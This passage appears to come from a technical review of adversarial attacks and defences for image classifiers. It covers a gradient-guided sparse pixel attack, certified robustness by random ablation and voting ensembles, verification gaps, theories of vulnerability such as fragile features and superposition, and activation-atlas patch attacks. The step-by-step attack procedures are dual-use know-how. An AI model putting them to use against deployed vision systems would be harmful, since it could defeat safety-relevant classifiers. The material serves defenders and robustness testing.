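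The gradient was more useful for choosing a pixel's new colour. Its signs pick out one of the eight extreme colours. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, that colour was the most damaging in 26 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess. On ImageNet, it was the most damaging in 15 to 23 percent. The gradient is also a fairly good guide to which existing changes an attack can undo, as the section on white-box attacks described.

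### Gradient-guided random search

From these measurements the researchers built a single attack, gradient-guided random search. It lets the gradient suggest each move but keeps the move only if the model's actual output gets worse:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, run the model, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Draw some unchanged pixels at random, favouring those with a large predicted effect.
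3. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, strongly favouring those that seem to contribute little.
4. Make the swap, giving each new pixel the extreme colour that its gradient's signs indicate.
5. Run the model. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap and use the new gradient. Otherwise undo it, and do not propose the same pixels again until a later swap succeeds.
6. Return to step 2 until the model errs or the steps run out. The swaps shrink from 80 percent of the k pixels to one or two.

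The random draws favor high-scoring pixels more strongly when the gradient is more reliable. A pixel's chance of selection is proportional to exp(z ÷ T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score lies above the average. For new pixels, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to restore, the gradient is more reliable, so T is 1 and the ratio is 7.4.

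Checking every move against the model has by far the largest effect. A calculation shows why. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker equally, and the attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones among them. Suppose also that the gradient says nothing about which ones help. An attack that accepts every step is then only drawing sets of 20 pixels blindly, and the chance that a given set succeeds is at most

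(number of ways to choose 10 of 20) × (50 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰ = 184,756 × (50 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰,

or about one in 70 million.

An attack that keeps only improvements can collect the helpful pixels one at a time. When it has none, a random swap adds one with a probability of 50 in 1,004, so finding the first takes about 20 steps on average. When it has nine, a useful swap must remove one of the 11 useless pixels and add one of the 41 helpful ones not yet included, which takes about 45 steps. All ten stages together take about 300 steps. This calculation assumes that the pixels' effects add up, which was nearly true in the measured networks. The sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and restoring another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of doing both.

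Experimental results are consistent with the calculation. When the researchers made their attack accept every swap, network A's robust accuracy rose from 4.6 to 26.1 percent. Using random colours instead of those suggested by the gradient weakened the attack by only 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests.

### Comparison with sparse-AutoAttack

The main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 combinations of a CIFAR-10 network and a pixel limit, and five ImageNet networks with a limit of 50 pixels. Gradient-guided random search was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight settings and about level on nine, where it was at most one percentage point behind. It was significantly weaker on one, where it reduced robust accuracy to 6.4 percent and sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 4.7 percent. It needs less than half as much computation as sparse-AutoAttack and ran 3.7 to 5 times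 as fast on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the networks.

| Network | Changed pixels | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, network A | 20 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, network B | 20 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, variant of network B | 20 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
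| ImageNet, no defence | 50 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 50 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

Fifty pixels are about 0.1 percent of an ImageNet input, while 20 pixels are about 2 percent of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing 50 pixels makes an undefended ImageNet network misclassify nearly every image. XCiT, a transformer, is the most robust of the five, but its robust accuracy under the new search falls from 44.6 percent with 20 changed pixels to 26.4 percent with 50 and 14.5 percent with 100.

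The last column matters most to a defender. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, the new search broke 455 images that the ensemble had missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that the new search had missed, so a tester who has enough compute should run both. It is still unclear why the new search beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the variant of network B, where every measurement of single moves suggests that the gradient is useless or worse.

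### Certificates from random ablation

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may still lower the figure. Certificates give a lower bound, since each one proves that, for one image, no change to at most r pixels can alter the model's answer. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one counterexample refutes a certificate but not a claim of 90 percent robust accuracy, which already allows for failures.

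The best-known certificate for a limited number of changed pixels is from Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). (Ablation here means hiding pixels, not switching off parts of a model.) They train a network to classify images from which most pixels are missing. To classify a new image, they keep e of its d pixels at random, blank out the rest and run the network on the result. They repeat this 10,000 times with different random pixels and choose the most frequent label.

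If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most of the random selections miss all of them. Those selections look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the network gives them the same labels. Only selections that include a changed pixel can produce a different vote, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) ÷ C(d, e),

where r is the number of changed pixels and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If the correct class has a share p, and p − Δ is above 0.5, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

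When 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels are kept, Δ is about 0.38 for 8 changed pixels and 0.41 for 9. An image whose correct class wins 90 percent of the votes is therefore certified against 8 changed pixels (0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52) but not 9 (0.90 − 0.41 = 0.49). Because p is estimated from a sample, Levine and Feizi use a cautious lower value, so each certificate is correct with at least 95 percent confidence.

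Keeping fewer pixels makes them less likely to include the attacker's changes, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. On MNIST, keeping 45 pixels gave 96.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images and a median certificate of 8 pixels, meaning that at least half of the test images were correctly classified and safe against 8 changes. Keeping 100 pixels raised the accuracy to 98.8 percent but halved the median certificate.

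In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) refined the calculation. They could certify a correct answer for 63.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 60.8 percent of ImageNet images with 5 changed pixels. They also proved that random ablation cannot give a larger certificate without assumptions about the network that labels the incomplete images.

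### Larger certificates from separate models

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the pixels among many small models so that no two see the same pixel, and lets the models vote. One changed pixel can then affect only one vote. If 70 models vote for "dog" and 40 for "cat", each changed vote narrows the lead of 30 by at most 2, so "dog" still wins after any 14 pixels change. A second round of voting between the top two classes increases the number of changed pixels the prediction is guaranteed to withstand.

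The table compares the methods, using Hammoudeh and Lowd's measurements for the refined version of random ablation.

| Images | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random ablation | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | Refined ablation | 93.1% | 10 pixels |
| MNIST | Separate models | 87.2% | 12 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | Random ablation | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
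| CIFAR-10 | Refined ablation | 64.7% | 10 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate models | 62.4% | 13 pixels |
| ImageNet | Random ablation | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

On CIFAR-10, the separate-model method with fewer models matched refined ablation's median of 10 pixels, and its accuracy was 75.0 percent, compared with 64.7 for refined ablation. The separate-model certificates hold with certainty and need about a hundred runs of small models instead of 100,000 runs of one network. The separate-model method also suits tabular data. On a weather dataset with 128 entries per example, its median certificate was 4 entries, compared with 1 for ablation. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports better certificates than earlier methods for most numbers of changed pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

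A larger ensemble of separate models can guarantee a correct answer on 41.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images even with 24 changed pixels. Attacks on only 20 pixels left network A with at most 3.8 percent accuracy and network B with at most 31.9 percent, so the ensemble's guaranteed accuracy is higher than either network could achieve, although the variant of network B might still be better. However, the defense lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An undefended network of the kind that Levine and Feizi used classifies 93 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and few users would accept 62 percent instead unless they expected frequent attacks.

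### Verifying an ordinary network and reporting the gap

The voting methods certify a new classifier built for the purpose. To certify an existing network, a verifier has to prove from the network's weights that the margin stays positive for every permitted change. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains why this is hard when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. Most verifiers work with convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members. The set of images with at most t changed pixels isn't convex, and the smallest box around it contains every possible image.

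However, the worst case of a linear function over these images is easy to compute by adding up the effects of the t most damaging pixels, as in the sorting procedure for linear models. Using this calculation in the leading exact verifier of the time made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin, then computes that function's lowest value over all allowed changes. If this value is positive, the image is safe. If not, the program splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by fixing one of the pixels that the attacker changes, and tries again. An exact solver handles the cases that can't be split any more. On 11 small networks with 5 changed pixels, the program verified 641 of the 740 images that a prior attack had failed to break, compared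 with 375 for the best earlier verifier.

One of those networks has 512 units and classified all 100 MNIST test images correctly, which makes both bounds easy to show. The attack was σ-zero.

| Changed pixels | Not broken by the attack | Verified as safe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 17 |

A tester should report the result for 5 pixels as "robust accuracy between 52 and 57 percent on these 100 images". For the five images that account for the gap, the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof of robustness. More computing time might raise the lower figure, and another attack might reduce the upper one. Testing only 100 images also adds a sampling error of about 10 points either way, so a claim about new images needs a wider range or a larger test.

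A certified lower bound and an attack's upper bound give a range for a model's robustness only if both come from the same model. For their MNIST classifier, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 pixels, while an attack needed a median of 31, so the true median lies between the two. Their ImageNet certificate does not apply to the ordinary ImageNet networks in the attack comparison, so a tester has only an upper bound for those networks. Exact verification is still far from working at that scale. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Deng and colleagues tried to verify ten images against changes to 3 pixels and succeeded for four.

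Even a narrow gap is only an average, and it can hide very weak cases. Jung and Szyller looked for such cases by mislabelling a few training images, chosen because a small change was likely to alter how the network classified them. After adversarial training, they tested how easily a small change to every pixel would make the network return to the true label. With 1 percent of the training images relabelled, this worked on 91.1 percent of the images the network had learned with the wrong label, while ordinary attacks with the same limit succeeded on 36.8 percent of correctly classified images. These cases probably exaggerate the danger to normal inputs, because a network has to memorise a wrong label against the evidence of similar images. A tester can look for naturally weak cases without retraining by recording the fewest changed pixels that caused each image to be misclassified and inspecting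 the images with the lowest counts.

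## Why a few small changes can overturn a prediction

An attack or a certificate measures how easily a model fails, but a defender who wants to repair the model also needs to know why it fails. There are three main explanations: the effects of many small input changes may add up, the model may rely on patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter, or it may represent more features than it has dimensions. More than one can be true of the same model, and each suggests a different repair.

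### Small effects that add up

In the first section's linear example, moving 1,000 inputs by 0.01 shifted the score as far as moving ten inputs by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason: many small changes add up. Engineers build these networks from units that behave almost linearly, such as rectified linear units, because they are easy to train. FGSM made a model with no hidden layers misclassify 99.9 percent of MNIST digits, compared with 89.4 percent for the deep network under the same limit on pixel changes. This is evidence against the explanation earlier researchers had given, that deep networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear.

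A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2 percent. However, such networks generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with similar units, every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attacks had a high error on its training data.

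An attack on an ensemble of twelve networks still produced an error rate of 91.1 percent, so the weakness was not a quirk of individual networks that averaging would remove. Training on inputs with random noise of the same size as the attack didn't help either.

This explanation fits sparse attacks less well. An attacker who can change only 20 pixels can add up only 20 effects, and a larger image only gives them more pixels to choose from. As the previous section showed, the gradient is also least reliable for large changes to single pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* also cast doubt on the linear assumption for FGSM. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people don't notice.

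As the first section's formula εmn implies, the damage to a linear model grows with the average size of its weights, so a defender can limit it by keeping the weights small during training. Against a sparse attack, which exploits only the few most damaging inputs, it helps to spread the weight over many inputs. Neither step is enough for a deep network, where the adding up of small changes is only part of the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the absolute weights in the first layer of one, even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 left it misclassifying more than 5 percent of its training digits.

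### Faint patterns that predict well

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the large weights arise because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. In the paper, a "feature" is any number that can be computed from an input. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every input, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's wording.

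In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas gives a dog's floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, because it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A fragile feature might be a very faint pattern that indicates the class but is easy to hide.

Two measurements are enough to show why an accurate model relies on fragile features. Suppose the first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance:

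first weight = 1 ÷ 1 = 1, second weight = 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10.

A typical input from the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 reduces the score by 0.2, but lowering the second by 0.2 reduces it by 2 and brings the input to the decision boundary. The classifier is vulnerable because it makes full use of a faint but reliable measurement, not because it learned incorrectly.

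To find out whether real networks do this, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on images with labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every cat becomes a "dog".
3. Alter the image slightly until the network gives that wrong class, and relabel the image to match.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

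To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. A network that used the set to learn what a cat looks like would call cats "dogs" and fail the test. But a network trained on this set classified 43.7 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. When the wrong class was chosen at random for each image, the network classified 63.3 percent correctly. The small changes to the images must have contained patterns that really predict the class.

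Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to small changes therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

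### What the mislabelled images don't show

Some of the new network's accuracy comes from robust features, because the altered images can contain traces of them when the wrong classes are chosen at random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on only ten robust features. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy when trained on the random-class images, but only 6.81 percent, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-rule images. The 43.7 percent result from the fixed-rule images is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 percent result from the random-class images.

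A network can also learn from wrong labels when nobody has altered the images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy. Wallace kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, labelled them with its wrong answers and trained a new network on them. The new network reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the normal test. A trained model's mistakes depend on what it has learned, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show how attacks work. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result supported their argument, because the new network was learning the old one's features both in this experiment and in their own.

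In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built altered images that contain no such features. The attack pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others, trained on the same data, on the correct class. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with a rule that moves each label to the next class. All figures are percentages, for attacks that limit the largest single change.

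| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy on correct labels | New network's accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to link what each picture showed to its false label, and learned almost nothing about the true classes. The same model therefore has some adversarial examples that use fragile features and others that come only from flaws in that model. The first row also shows that the original result depends on the attack. Here, the new network trained on PGD images learned the false labels better than the true ones, but it learned the true ones better when the limit was on the Euclidean change.

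Nakkiran also produced a fragile network from data with no fragile features. Each image was entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1) with slight noise, and 10 percent had the wrong label. A simple rule could still classify the images correctly after changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was also robust after one pass through the data. But after it was trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost all test images.

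Ilyas and colleagues accept that such flaws exist and claim only that fragile features exist too, so models would stay vulnerable even if researchers fixed every flaw. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful those features are outside classification. It scored them under three other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. In ordinary classification on CIFAR-10, fragile and robust features scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.854, but in the worst case across all the kinds of training, fragile features scored 0.307 and robust ones 0.791. This suggests that fragile features are largely shortcuts for assigning labels.

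Defenders can reduce wrong labels and overfitting by using cleaner data and stopping training earlier. But to address fragile features, they need to change what the model is allowed to learn, usually through adversarial training. This lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs because the features carry real information.

### Features that share directions

Superposition is one possible explanation of what happens inside the model when an attacker exploits fragile features in the data. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which is common. For example, Stevinson and colleagues point out that the ResNet-18 network computes ImageNet's 1,000 class scores from 512 activations. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another in that space, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap.

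As in the first section, treat the layer's activations h as a sum of feature directions. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ its activation. To read feature j, the next layer multiplies h by vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's true activation. The rest is interference, the false signal from other active features. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

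Take a "dog" feature that is absent from a photograph, so its true activation is 0, and suppose that 50 other features each overlap it by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might activate three of them by 0.3 each, which adds a false signal of 3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09. The network can learn to ignore this by subtracting 0.1 from the reading and replacing negative results with zero. Now an attacker raises all 50 features by 0.05 each. The false signal from these increases is

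50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25,

and 0.15 remains after the subtraction. Each increase contributes only 0.005. If the 50 changes went up or down at random, they would typically add up to about 0.035, which the network would ignore.

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, but over features instead of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat it at every layer, because the false signals from one layer become inputs to the next.

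Overlap doesn't always give the attacker a larger effect for the same total change. The 50 increases have a Euclidean size of 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35, and a change of that size to the dog feature alone would raise its reading by 0.35 instead of 0.25. But changing the dog feature directly could mean putting something doglike into the picture, whereas slight increases in 50 unrelated features may leave the picture looking unchanged.

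Interference could also help explain sparse attacks, since one altered pixel may slightly activate many features at once. This is still an inference, because the main studies of superposition and robustness used attacks that spread small changes over the whole input.

### Measuring superposition

In a small artificial network, researchers can choose the features and measure their overlap exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. A network can pack rare features closely together because they are seldom active at the same time.

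The more features a network packed into each dimension, the more damage an attack did. For one of the two attacks tested, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. But vulnerability dipped when the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Networks trained on attacked inputs packed in fewer features and were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

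In a real network, nobody knows the true features in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe in its basic form. For a layer with activations h, it works as follows:

1. Compute a strength for each of many dictionary features: z = max(0, Wh + b). There are more of these features than the layer has units.
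2. Reconstruct the activations as h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction from the dictionary.
3. Adjust W, b and the directions to reduce the loss: the squared length of h − h′, plus λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …).
4. Repeat this for the activations from many inputs.

The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.04 and strengths that add up to 2 has a loss of 0.24. One with a squared error of 0.10 and strengths that add up to 1 has a loss of 0.20, so training moves toward the second reconstruction even though it is less accurate. Another version, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

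Gorton and Lewis use the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. If a layer represents more features, a dictionary of fixed size has to cover more of them, and more are likely to be active at once. When the features' directions are crowded together, the autoencoder may also represent one strong feature as several others or leave out weak ones.

One study trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had made robust to ImageNet attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, reconstruction errors were lower for the more robust networks. Attacks also activated more dictionary features, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the attack. In the last stage of the network, unaltered images activated 126 features on average, compared with 351 for images attacked with PGD and 128 for images attacked with FGSM.

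Both results fit the superposition explanation without proving it. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower errors, but the 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they didn't test for confounding causes. For instance, adversarial training might simplify activations in ways unrelated to overlap. A comparison with random noise would also show whether any unusual image activates more features. Most importantly, Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, and nobody has yet done this in a large model.

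### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, that the overlaps determine which inputs an attacker should change. Their artificial network first compresses its inputs x into a few dimensions, h = Wₑx, and then computes a score for each class from h. To raise the score of class k as far as possible above that of class j, with a limited Euclidean change, the attacker should use

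δ proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where wₖ and wⱼ are the directions of the two classes. Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its own class's direction and the difference wₖ − wⱼ.

Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). An attack that pushes the prediction from A to B moves along B − A = (−1, 1). This lowers the value along A by 1 and raises the value along B by 1. It also raises the value along C by −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, because C overlaps B more than A. With a third dimension, C could be at right angles to both A and B, and the attack would not change the value along C.

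The cosine similarity between this prediction and the attacks PGD found was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

That match would be close with or without superposition. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also warns that the formula alone doesn't establish the cause.

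The experiments that varied the amount of compression are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change large enough to alter the model's answer also altered the true class. Adding classes without adding dimensions lowered accuracy under attack. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged.

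They then trained vision transformers on four sets of images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. In one case, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in these other scores.

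| Images | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The prediction works best when the classes are most crowded. With one dimension per class on CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Overlap between classes therefore predicts an attack's side effects better than it predicts the network's vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

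A network can become crowded even without a narrow layer. In a CIFAR-10 transformer with 384 dimensions, increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variation from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Shrinking the weights because of the linear explanation may therefore push the classes closer together. A defender who does this should measure robust accuracy before and after.

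If superposition is the main cause, the obvious fix is to give features more room by widening the layers or reducing the number of features. Gorton and Lewis expect this to involve a tradeoff, since superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one.

### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If attacks work through overlap, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues found that it doesn't always. Their measure starts with each dictionary feature's share p of the total activation across many inputs, and converts the shares into an effective number of features:

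F = exp(−the sum of p × ln p).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. The level of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer, so four features with equal shares in a layer of two units give a level of 2.

Adversarial training increased a network's effective number of features by up to 100 percent when it had to distinguish only two classes, but cut it by up to 60 percent when there were ten. The number also fell in small networks and rose in large ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds features for defence if it has spare capacity, and otherwise has to drop some.

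This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is demanding for a ResNet18, so a loss of features would fit both sets of results. The two groups also measured different things, and a layer can have more evenly used features and still be easy to reconstruct. Bereska and colleagues caution that their counts depend on how well the autoencoder works, and they don't claim to have established causation. A defender therefore shouldn't treat a fall in superposition as proof that a repair worked, or a rise as proof that it failed.

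Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training removes. The artificial network again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, but 30 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. This would connect superposition with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because adversarial training would discard fragile features first, leaving fewer features to share space.

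However, the set-up favours that result. When 10 percent of the features are active, a typical input has a length of about 10. The attack is a tenth of that, or about 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. The network also had to reconstruct its inputs rather than classify them, so the weak features were easy to overwrite but didn't predict a label. It is still unknown whether real classifiers discard fragile features in the same order.

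### Why attacks transfer

In all three explanations, attacks transfer because separately trained models learn similar things. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. In their test, when a linear model and a deep network both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the deep network and a radial basis function network.

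Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same fragile features. They trained five architectures on the altered, relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. Nakkiran's images fit this pattern, since new networks learned almost nothing from them and the images rarely fooled other networks.

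Stevinson and colleagues could control how similar the models were inside. They trained artificial networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data:

- **Independent features.** Each network arranged its directions differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred.
- **Features active in pairs.** The arrangements were partly alike, and 33 percent transferred.
- **Features active in a repeating cycle.** The arrangements were nearly identical except for rotation, and 98 percent transferred.

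Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the best attack, which depends only on how the directions overlap. But the rotation does affect anyone who works on the activations directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. Any altered input that fools one also fools the other, but a change added to the first network's activations is very unlikely to have the same effect when added to the second's. For the same reason, a defender who retrains a model should also refit any detector that uses its activations, including one built on a sparse autoencoder.

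Transfer can also help a defender find the cause of a weakness. The defender can retrain the model from several new random starting weights and try the original attacks on the copies. If most of the attacks still work, the cause is probably in the data or in what all the models learn from it, and retraining in the same way won't remove it. If few of the attacks work, they are exploiting something particular to the original model, and wrong labels and overfitting are the first things to check. The result applies only to the attack used, since Nakkiran's network was almost equally vulnerable to attacks that transferred about half the time and to attacks that hardly ever did.

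## Predicting attacks by inspecting the model

The researchers in the previous section usually started with an attack and then looked for its cause. A defender could also start with the model, study how it represents its inputs, and work out which changes would fool it. This could reveal attacks that a search would miss, because a search tries only the kinds of change its designer thought of. For example, a program that can only change 50 scattered pixels won't find that a handwritten note can fool the model.

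The method has four steps:

1. Map the features that the model uses at some layer, for instance by finding which inputs activate each unit most.
2. Look for a feature that raises the score of a class it should have nothing to do with.
3. Predict a specific input change from it, such as "adding this object to pictures of class A will make the model answer B".
4. Test the prediction on inputs that played no part in the first three steps, and compare the result with a control, such as a patch of random noise of the same size.

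The control matters because any patch covers part of the picture and may cause an error simply by hiding the object.

### A baseball and a grey whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. They built each map, or activation atlas, as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network and record the activations of one layer at a random position in each image.
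2. Arrange the million sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. For each average, generate a picture that produces similar activations, and estimate which classes those activations support.

The estimate in step 4 is a form of attribution, applied to a hidden layer instead of to pixels:

contribution to class c = h · (gradient of the score of class c with respect to h),

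where h stands for the activations. Suppose that a pattern contributes 1.5 to "great white shark" and −0.5 to "grey whale". Adding something to a whale photograph that produces this pattern should then lower the margin by about 2.

Carter and colleagues compared these two classes and found that one pattern on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball as well as a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, it classified the image as a baseball, which was arguably correct because the picture contained one.

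Another comparison suggested that the network recognised a scuba diver's air tank with the same pattern it used for steam locomotives. A third suggested that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan would make the network label it a wok. The noodle attack worked less well, as expected from the atlas, because the noodle pattern counted only slightly towards "wok".

In a larger test, the researchers pasted sets of ten patches into 1,000 images of the class under attack. The patches changed the model's answer to the predicted class in about two-fifths of the images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and the most effective size. They also compared each attack with a patch of random noise.

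These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the test images came from ImageNet's training set, as did the images used to build the atlas, and because Carter and colleagues chose the best corner and size for the patches after testing. They tested only one network and note that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. They also say that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably. But by their account, they found these patches through the atlas before they knew to look for them.

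### Neurons that respond to written words

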